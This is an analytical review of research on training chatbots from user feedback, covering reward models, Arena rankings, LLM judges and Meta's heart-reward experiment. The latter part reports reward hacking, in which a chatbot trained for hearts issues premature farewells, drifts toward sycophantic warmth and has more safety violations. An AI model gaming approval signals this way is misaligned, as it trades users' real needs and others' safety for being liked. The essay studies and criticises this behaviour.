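Jin and colleagues also report that feedback raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from a mathematics dataset in which annotators had marked the faulty steps, and simulated users who made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". This shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but not that ordinary users would find the errors, since the simulated users got them from the annotators.

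### Learning directly from the follow-up

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither new answers nor a reward model. In the paper's example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

The model now processes the request twice, once as it originally stood and once with the objection added as a future message that should guide the answer. Both times, it calculates how probable each token of its earlier answer is. The comparison gives every token an "advantage":

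advantage = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 50% to 5% and raises that of "YES" from 60% to 90%. The advantages are log(0.1) = −2.3 and log(1.5) = 0.4. Training then makes "YES" more likely and "water" much less likely in reply to the original request. The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a version of itself that has read the follow-up. If the user had changed the subject instead, the follow-up should barely change the probabilities, and the model would learn little. Heat maps of 24 conversations show this contrast between relevant and unrelated follow-ups.

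They also give a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. It assumes that users tend to send the next message that brings them the most reward, and that a model shown this message revises its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. For a request x and a response y, the advantage of the whole response, averaged over the user's possible follow-ups, is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

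where r is the user's hidden reward, and Z is the average of exp(reward) over the follow-ups one would expect from the request alone. The researchers interpret this as maximising the user's reward up to a normalising term.

But Z depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when comparing two responses. If one response is worth 5 to the user whatever they type next, and another is worth 1, the expression equals 0 for both. The assumption about Bayes' rule also fits the method poorly. The objection "I said YES or NO only" is evidence that the answer contained more than YES or NO, so by Bayes' rule it should make "YES, water is wet." more probable. The method lowers that probability only because the model is prompted to treat the follow-up as guidance. The derivation therefore adds little to the case for the method, which depends on the experiments.

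The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups. They tested the models on a newer version of Arena-Hard, which scores hard prompts and creative writing separately.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
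| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear loss was Qwen3-4B's 1.2-point drop on hard prompts, which test mathematics and coding. The same model made the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, while no other gain exceeded 2.6 points. The researchers had chosen the learning rate using Qwen3-4B.

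Copying the logged answers can't account for these gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat conversations, which was the same size as the WildFeedback set but had fewer follow-ups containing feedback. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for WildFeedback, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly. More feedback went with more improvement, although the WildFeedback conversations may also differ from the random sample in other ways.

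The same method can fit a model to one person's taste, at least when that person is simulated. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. After 50 interactions, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with its starting point, and after 200 interactions it won more than 95%. Qwen3-8B also judged these comparisons, using the same description of the user's taste and told to ignore factual correctness. When the researchers reversed the user's taste, the trained model soon adapted. The method quickly satisfied a clearly stated preference in this experiment, but real users seldom state theirs so clearly or consistently.

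A user's follow-up may also mix corrections that apply to everyone with personal preferences. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the two before training. Their system, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into parts and compares each part with the original request. It labels a part "Fix" if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, such as a correction of a false statement, and "Spec" if it narrows the choice among valid answers, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. It labels ambiguous or conflicting remarks and new requests "Null", and the model learns nothing from them.

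Fixes change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Specs train a separate component, which takes the request and the default answer and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement. This addresses the vegan pasta problem directly, but the second component must still predict which new users would want the refinement. Li and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from feedback: MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, and WildFB, which consists of WildChat conversations labelled for user satisfaction.

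### Training a reward model on users' reactions

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildFB and used the log to train a reward model. An open language model sorted users' follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the unclear cases in the middle and kept about 186,000 labelled answers, scored from 1 to 4. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probabilities that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.7. This reward estimates a level of satisfaction and can be compared across prompts, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero.

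On benchmarks for reward models, the larger version of WildReward beat eight conventional models, some with 70 billion parameters, at picking factually correct answers and at ignoring misleading differences in style. On a test of predicting which answer people prefer, it scored 62.5%, and four of the eight scored higher. These results suggest that WildReward learned more about correctness than about preferences, although Peng and colleagues conclude that it captures authentic human preferences. Users who point out errors would teach it about correctness.

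The researchers then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 prompts from a different dataset. During training, Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, and DPO trained it on the ones WildReward scored highest and lowest. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, replaced WildReward. Training with WildReward produced higher scores than training with ArmoRM on five of the six benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 (41.3 against 37.9) and Arena-Hard (63.5 against 57.7), but a lower score on MMLU-Pro (48.9 against 50.3). When Llama generated all the answers before training began, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6.

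Both reward models were tested with the same prompts and the same model writing the answers, so those don't explain WildReward's lead over ArmoRM. But the base model could, because WildReward starts from Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3 model behind ArmoRM. A fairer comparison would be between WildReward and a Qwen3 reward model trained on annotators' preference pairs.

The researchers found and corrected the labels for about 572 cases, or about 0.3% of the dataset, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. The correction raised the rate at which the smaller version of WildReward chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

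Jin and colleagues also tried using a reward model to satisfy individual users. They summarised each user's history in a short description, gave it to Athene as input, and used Athene to pick the best and worst of 64 answers to each prompt. Training on these picks raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 77.9%, the highest figure in any of these experiments. The same training without the user descriptions reached 77.0%, and the two were level on Arena-Hard. The descriptions helped on the user-based test, where the win rate was 51.3% with them and 47.9% without.

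### Separating feedback from better answers and better prompts

The two rewriting experiments give the clearest evidence about feedback because they keep the prompts and the answer-writer the same and change only whether the answer-writer has access to the user's message. Access to the message raised scores on the standard benchmarks by about a point in Jin's experiment, but lowered every WildBench score in Liu's. The 5.7-point gain in the user-based test fits premise 2 better, but a language model stood in for the users.

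Self-distillation has no stronger model writing the answers, so its gains are harder to attribute to anything except the follow-ups. Even so, the instruction to use a future message as guidance might change the model's answers regardless of the message's content. Training on answers paired with follow-ups from unrelated conversations would test this. If the benchmark gains disappeared, the content of the feedback must have produced them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that unrelated messages barely change the probabilities in a few examples, but they didn't train a model on such messages.

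The choice of prompts also affects scores. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts, and it scored 56.2 on WildBench when the training prompts came from WildChat and 49.0 when they came from LMSYS. WildBench draws on the same source as WildChat, so the WildChat prompts were similar to the test requests. Collecting data from more users also helped. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from 10 users, and Peng and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in users improved their reward model at every dataset size. More users bring more varied prompts and more varied reactions, and neither experiment separates the two effects.

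The models that these experiments trained on feedback and scored on benchmarks all have about 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A company with one of the strongest models has no better model to distil from, so the contribution of the feedback itself matters most to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from a follow-up because they understand it better. But larger models also make fewer of the mistakes that users complain about, and the complaints in WildChat are mostly about answers from GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4.

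## User-preference scores and benchmark scores

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, access to users' messages helped the model much more on a test of what users would like than on standard benchmarks. The claim that a model trained on feedback fits its users better than benchmarks show rests on results like this. However, a language model judged the answers on all the tests. The tests also differ in where their prompts come from and in what the judge knew about the user, and either difference could explain the gap.

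### From a complaint to a score

*WildFeedback* scores models on users' preferences with a method called checklist-guided evaluation. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, receives a full page of formal prose, and replies, "Way too long, and I don't talk like that." GPT-4 reads the conversation, finds the original request, and writes a checklist of what the user wanted, in sentences such as "The user prefers a short letter in informal language." Two models then answer the original request without seeing the complaint. GPT-4 compares their answers using the checklist, writes an analysis, and chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

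GPT-4's instructions are to use the checklist as a guide, "but do not limit your assessment to the checklist". It can still choose a long, formal letter for other reasons, so the score combines the user's preferences with GPT-4's own criteria in unknown proportions.

User-preference scores and benchmark scores can conflict. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 500 training pairs, each with one answer meant to suit the user's wishes. Without a checklist summarising those wishes, GPT-4 often favoured the other answer. With the checklist, it chose the tailored answer more often, which is unsurprising because the model that wrote that answer had worked from the same summary. But GPT-4's choices without the checklist suggest that a judge without information about the user may reward something other than what the user asked for.

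On the main test, which has 540 items, the team compared LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback with LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback. Without the checklist, the WildFeedback version won 45.5% of comparisons (about 246) and lost 38.8% (about 210). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With the checklist, the WildFeedback version's win rate rose to 50.8%, or about 29 more wins.

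A higher win rate with the checklist could mean that the model learned what users commonly want, or that it learned GPT-4's way of interpreting complaints. GPT-4 wrote the summaries used to create both the training answers and the test's checklists. If GPT-4 tended to read "make this shorter" as a request for brief answers in general, when users wanted only one paragraph shortened, the misreading would affect both the training and the test, and the score would still rise.

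To check GPT-4's judgments, six expert annotators applied the checklists to 200 conversations, with at least two annotators per conversation, and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in 57% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another in 63%. The corresponding kappas, 0.37 and 0.44, imply that guessing would produce agreement in about a third of cases, so GPT-4 did much better than chance. But because the annotators also used the checklists, their agreement with GPT-4 is not evidence that it understood the complaints.

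### Which users the test represents

To choose the test items, the team sorted users' requests and preferences into 70 clusters and took the ten items with the most typical preferences from each. They then removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks, which left 540 items, all from users who don't appear in the training data. The researchers wanted typical preferences because a model can't guess that a particular person would like a vegan recipe.

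This is reasonable, but it leaves out people with unusual wishes, so a model could serve typical users at their expense without scoring lower. The items also don't represent a true majority, because each cluster supplied the same number of items before the final clean-up, however many conversations it contained. Rare kinds of request therefore count about as much as common ones.

Every test item also comes from a conversation in which the user was dissatisfied. Suppose 90 out of 100 people are happy with a detailed answer and 10 ask for a shorter one. A model that learns to answer briefly will do better on the 10 complaints, but the test doesn't include the other 90, who now get less detail than they wanted.

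GPT-4 found the complaints, summarised them, wrote many of the training answers and judged the results. The researchers note that language models tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote. This bias could explain part of the trained models' lead over the untrained ones, but it is less likely to explain their lead over the UltraFeedback version, which had also learned from GPT-4. The users who complained never saw the new answers. The test therefore supports only the claim that the trained models better match GPT-4's account of what dissatisfied ChatGPT users typically wanted.

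### Benchmarks that predict votes

Most chat benchmarks are also meant to measure preference. On Chatbot Arena, the visitor who asks a question also votes on the answers. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a single overall score for each model. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from the Arena, and AlpacaEval's length correction were both justified by how closely they track the Arena's rankings. A high score on either benchmark in effect predicts that Arena visitors would vote for the model. Comparing "user preferences" with "benchmarks" is therefore partly a comparison of WildChat users who complained with Arena visitors who voted.

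The forecast may fail for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. Conversations from the Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. With GPT-4o as judge, the three copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve tested knowledge.

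The site, now called Arena, objects that nobody voted in the experiment, so there is no evidence that the model would have risen on the real leaderboard. This is correct, but it also raises a doubt about Arena-Hard. Either Arena visitors would have liked the retrained model much better, or the benchmark stops tracking their votes once a developer trains on Arena data. Only a vote on the three copies could show which is true. Gains on Arena-Hard from training on other chat logs need the same caution. Phi 3's rise after training on WildFeedback is no larger than the gain Singh's team produced by changing the mix of training data.

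Arena visitors are an unusual group, too. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. This repetition helps companies that receive many of the prompts, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

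The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same, but the share of English prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. Singh's team found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, whose scores still reflect an older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

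### Length and formatting

An answer can win votes because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024), the research group that created Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control" to adjust the ranking for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The adjustment adds a term to the formula behind the scores:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × (style of A − style of B)

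The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. For each of the four features, the site uses the votes to estimate a weight w, which represents how much a difference in that feature usually sways voters. Suppose A wins 64% of votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.58, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.18 is the difference in strength, so A would win only about 54% of votes if the two models wrote in the same style. AlpacaEval's correction similarly estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

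Correcting scores for length and formatting can remove too much. Long answers often contain more useful material, so the weight for length partly reflects substance. Some readers also want headings and lists, and the correction discounts that real preference. Raw scores are closer to what voters liked, though adjusted scores are a better guide to content. The correction also covers only four countable features, so it doesn't account for warmth, flattery or emoji.

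### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public release lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. The Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the matchups, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. They said that Meta appeared to have optimised the experimental version for human approval.

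The votes accurately reflected visitors' preference for the model they saw, but the ranking misled people because Meta released a different model to the public. The episode suggests that a lively manner can win votes, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Singh's team found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena in March 2025, shortly before the release. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but choosing the best of several noisy scores still raises the published score on average.

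The size of the advantage from testing multiple versions is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A model that leads another by 11 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

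New votes would not remove an advantage gained by choosing a version that people really preferred. The Decoder reports that Arena's operators defend this use of the site, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". Their defence depends on the assumption that Arena votes represent what users want elsewhere.

Arena has since changed its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site removes an early-access model from the ranking if the public release differs from the version visitors tested. Pre-release scores remain preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several versions privately. Arena also lists the range of ranks each model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

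Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further corrections. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats it had turned into two-model comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both effects by adding terms to the formula, as it does for style.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on multi-step tasks by what users do, including downloading files, retrying and expressing disapproval. One measure originally tracked only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none got no credit. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every response it could judge.

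Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two more rankings from July 2026. One takes factual accuracy into account. The other, AutoEval, uses reward models trained on past votes, and Arena presents it as a way to rank models as soon as they come out. AutoEval forecasts the votes faster, but it isn't an independent check on them, since any bias in the votes would carry over to the reward models.

### Whether a language model can judge for the user

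Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well an LLM judge detects the faults that users complain about. In one experiment, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each original answer with a copy containing a planted error and chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. The two answers were otherwise almost identical, which made the error easy to find.

Competing answers on a benchmark differ in many ways, and so do the rewrites that models made with and without the complaint. This made the judge's task harder when only the rewrite with the complaint had fixed the error. In 205 such cases with rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time and the faulty one 39% of the time, and called the rest ties. In 574 cases with rewrites by the weaker Qwen3-8B, it chose the corrected answer 81% of the time. The corresponding rates for real complaints, where it was less clear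 which rewrites had worked, were lower, at 34% and 54%.

A judge seems most likely to miss errors that it couldn't have fixed on its own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's rewrites, it was right in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without the user's complaint, and in 72% of cases where it needed the complaint to fix it.

Polished style also influences the judge's choices. The rewrites made without the complaint had more style changes and fewer content changes. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash revised each of its faulty rewrites twice, once with the complaint and once without. Among 123 cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time.

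These failures are compatible with the earlier finding that strong judges agree with people on more than 80% of comparisons. If one comparison in ten depends on something only the user knows, a judge that is right in 34% of those and 86% of the rest still has an overall agreement of 81%. A judge can therefore have high average agreement and still fail in the cases where user feedback has the most to contribute.

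For this reason, the experiments on conversation logs may have underestimated the value of feedback. In Liu's experiment, showing the complaints lowered WildBench scores, perhaps because the judge overlooked the corrections, or perhaps because the answers were worse.

Don-Yehiya's team has no human verdicts on the paired rewrites because people found long answers on specialised subjects too hard to compare. Arena visitors may have the same difficulty. If so, an LLM judge could predict their votes well and still be a poor substitute for a user who runs the code and finds that it fails.

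### When two gains are independent evidence

Two scores are independent evidence for a claim only if an error that raises one wouldn't also raise the other. In the WildFeedback experiments, GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses for both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so any bias it has toward a particular style could have raised both scores. The table applies the same reasoning to the other measures.

| Measure | Source of prompts | Judge | Criteria | When a gain is independent evidence |
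|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Arena visitors | The visitor who asked | The visitor's own | Checks any LLM-judged score, unless the developer trained on Arena data or chose the model by its votes |
| Arena-Hard | Arena visitors | LLM | General quality | Adds little to Arena votes; confirms AlpacaEval 2 on new prompts, but fully only with a different judge |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Five existing datasets | LLM | General quality, adjusted for length | Shows that a gain on Arena-Hard isn't limited to Arena prompts, but not that users would agree |
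| MT-Bench | 80 questions written for the test | LLM | General quality | Same as for AlpacaEval 2 |
| WildBench | The same source as WildChat | LLM | Checklist for each task | Independent of Arena prompts, but not of training on WildChat |
| WildFeedback test | WildChat users who complained | GPT-4 | GPT-4's summary of the complaint | Adds new criteria to the general benchmarks, but shares prompts, criteria and judge with WildFeedback's training data |
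| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | Researchers and exam-style questions | Program or answer key | Fixed rules or correct answers | Independent of any judge's taste, but no evidence that users are more satisfied |

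## Being liked, being helpful and being harmless

Users can give votes or hearts to answers that don't help them, or that help them hurt someone else. So even where training on user feedback gives people more of the answers they like, it remains unclear whether those answers serve the user's purpose and whether they harm anyone.

### Who judges what

The usual definitions come from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They say a helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it lacks, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as a request for help building a website in assembly language. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when giving sensitive advice.

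An appendix to the paper sets a higher standard, under which a helpful assistant always tries to act in people's best interests. Helpfulness and harmlessness can then be defined in terms of each other, if being harmed is never in a person's best interest and failing to act in that interest always harms them. Askell and colleagues keep the two separate because they find it easier in practice to distinguish between actively harming someone and withholding a benefit. They think honesty also reduces to helpfulness and harmlessness, since people value it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats honesty in a chatbot as a practical virtue that adds to helpfulness and makes serious harm less likely.

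Helpfulness and harmlessness can be merged into one goal for only one person at a time. If someone wants a bomb to use against others, the assistant can't serve that person's wishes without harming the others, however the two terms are defined. A developer therefore has to decide whom the assistant should serve.

Narrower notions are more useful for testing a training method, because different people can judge each of them. Only the user can say whether they like a response. Helpfulness is how well the response serves the user's task and aims, and an annotator or an LLM judge usually estimates it from outside the conversation. The people a response could harm have the best claim to judge harmlessness, but they are often absent from the conversation, so annotators judge on their behalf. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an LLM judge one prompt for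 deciding whether a response is harmful and another for deciding which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote. The second prompt mentions that people also upvote what is interesting or entertaining.

Four invented cases show how the notions come apart.

| Case | Liked? | Helpful? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks if they can still sue for their deposit, and the model correctly answers that the deadline has passed | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
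| A man asks how to read his partner's messages in secret, and the model refuses | No | Not for what he wants | Yes |
| The same man gets instructions that work | Yes | Yes, for what he wants | No |
| A worried user asks what a letter from the tax office means, and the model replies that everything will work out | Quite possibly | No | Only if the letter needs no action |

A model trained on approval alone would learn the wrong lesson from all four cases. The third case also depends on the definition of helpfulness. Askell's team ask for help only where it isn't harmful, so by their definition the spying instructions aren't helpful. The narrower definition separates helpfulness from harmlessness, so an experiment can measure the conflict between them.

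### Learning from separate judgments

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In some sessions, paid crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

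Reward models trained mainly on judgments of either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Refusing to answer is safe for nearly any dangerous request but useless for an ordinary one, so a reward model that has learned to assess only one of these qualities will often rank the worse reply higher on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger ones did so more easily. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that assistants trained on both kinds of judgment were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness alone.

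Early on, many of the models trained on the mixture gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the harmlessness data. Because the crowdworkers always picked the worse response, the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, and a bare refusal scored close to the maximum. The team partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts. They also recommend having workers pick the best response, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and talk the user out of it.

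### Meta's experiment with hearts

In these experiments, paid workers made all the judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added users' approval as a third reward and tested the result on live users of Meta's chatbot. They argue that annotators who follow guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

Users of the chatbot can press on a message to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, while the same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These figures control for first-day usage, but people who already liked the chatbot would be more likely both to give hearts and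 to return.

The team trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict which messages would get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But the two messages come from different conversations, so the model could do well just by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. To test whether such unpaired data could teach a reward model to compare answers, the team randomly kept one answer from each pair in an existing preference dataset. Accuracy fell by only 3%. However, the random choice made each prompt equally likely to appear with the preferred answer or the rejected one, so the prompt alone couldn't help the model predict the label. Real hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the prompt is a strong clue to whether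 a message has one.

A second check is more convincing. The researchers gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of Meta's chat model, none of them trained directly for hearts, and scored the responses with the reward model. Because the prompts were the same, differences in the scores had to come from the responses. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions live. The reward model could therefore predict which version would get more hearts, but this doesn't show that hearts measure how satisfied people are.

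Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version used two rewards learned from annotators' judgments, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Only the weight on hearts varied. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded the hearts each version received on at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
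|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper reports gains of 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the aggressive one. The larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages, or one for every 3,600. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts for the moderate version and from 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. The paper calculates these intervals as if every message were independent, but Meta randomised users, not messages, and one user can leave many hearts. The true intervals are probably wider, and the moderate gain could be noise.

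The test also doesn't show why the share of messages that received hearts rose. More users may have been pleased, or the same number may have been more willing to tap the heart. Every user of the aggressive version got the changed model, even though 998,720 of every million messages received no heart.

### Warmth and goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. Among the most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

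The trained models also began to close conversations. Both versions trained for hearts ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline did. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes answered a series of unclear messages with repeated farewells. People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training for hearts taught the model to say goodbye. The researchers report this reward hacking only for the aggressive version, although the share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate one.

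But the goodbyes can't account for much of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more goodbyes per million messages than the baseline. Even if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which would remain without the goodbyes.

Whether the warmth is an improvement depends on what the user wants. For someone who wants company, a kind reply may be most of the help they need. The person with the tax letter needs to know what it says, and warmth may only make them less likely to ask again. At worst, warmth becomes sycophancy.

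### What the hearts cost

Han's team report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score mean little because the scale has no fixed zero, so the gaps between scores are more informative. The team trained the helpfulness reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the scores follow that formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. For the aggressive version, the gap of 0.25 gives 56%. This conversion is rough because it treats the average gap as if it held for every prompt.

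Some of the loss in helpfulness may have causes other than a conflict between hearts and helpfulness. The researchers found that scores for the two generally rose together. Adding a third reward reduced the helpfulness reward's share of the total weight from 70% to 64% and then 54%, and the researchers also point to a limited training budget. A fourth version, with the same extra weight on a reward unrelated to approval, would show how much helpfulness falls from dilution alone.

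The scores for hearts and safety conflicted. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model penalised even justified refusals. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of its training data, which helped only slightly, and they relied on the safety reward to offset the bias, which it did not fully do. Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, or 13 to 14 more per thousand test prompts. Refusals of acceptable requests also fell, by 1.1 and 0.3 points, which users would welcome. The paper reports these rates without margins of error, so the small differences between the two trained versions may be due to chance. Still, its claim to have raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is too generous.

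A good defence of the experiment is that the helpfulness score predicts what annotators would choose, so a lower score may only show that users and annotators want different things. Annotators' guidelines also reflect somebody's preferences, and annotators are not very reliable. Bai's team found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Although the crowdworkers were told to reward honesty, they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, which a user who needed the page would have discovered by clicking. On this view, the moderate version gave users a manner they liked better, with a loss that annotators would barely notice.

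I find the defence persuasive about tone, but it doesn't apply to farewells in the middle of a conversation, which help nobody. It also doesn't apply to safety, because a user's approval can't make up for harm to someone else.

### Adding rewards up or setting limits

Han's team gave each reward its own set of prompts. For each prompt assigned to hearts, the model wrote four answers, and the heart score alone determined which was best. Training on those prompts did not check whether a cheerful farewell was also useful. The team suggests that future training should use the heart score to choose only among answers that score high on helpfulness.

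A minimum helpfulness score can lead to a different choice than a weighted sum, even when both rewards score the same answer. Suppose answer A solves the user's problem and scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, while answer B is less substantial but warmer and scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, A gets 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 and B gets 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, so B ranks higher. If answers must score at least 0.7 for helpfulness, only A qualifies.

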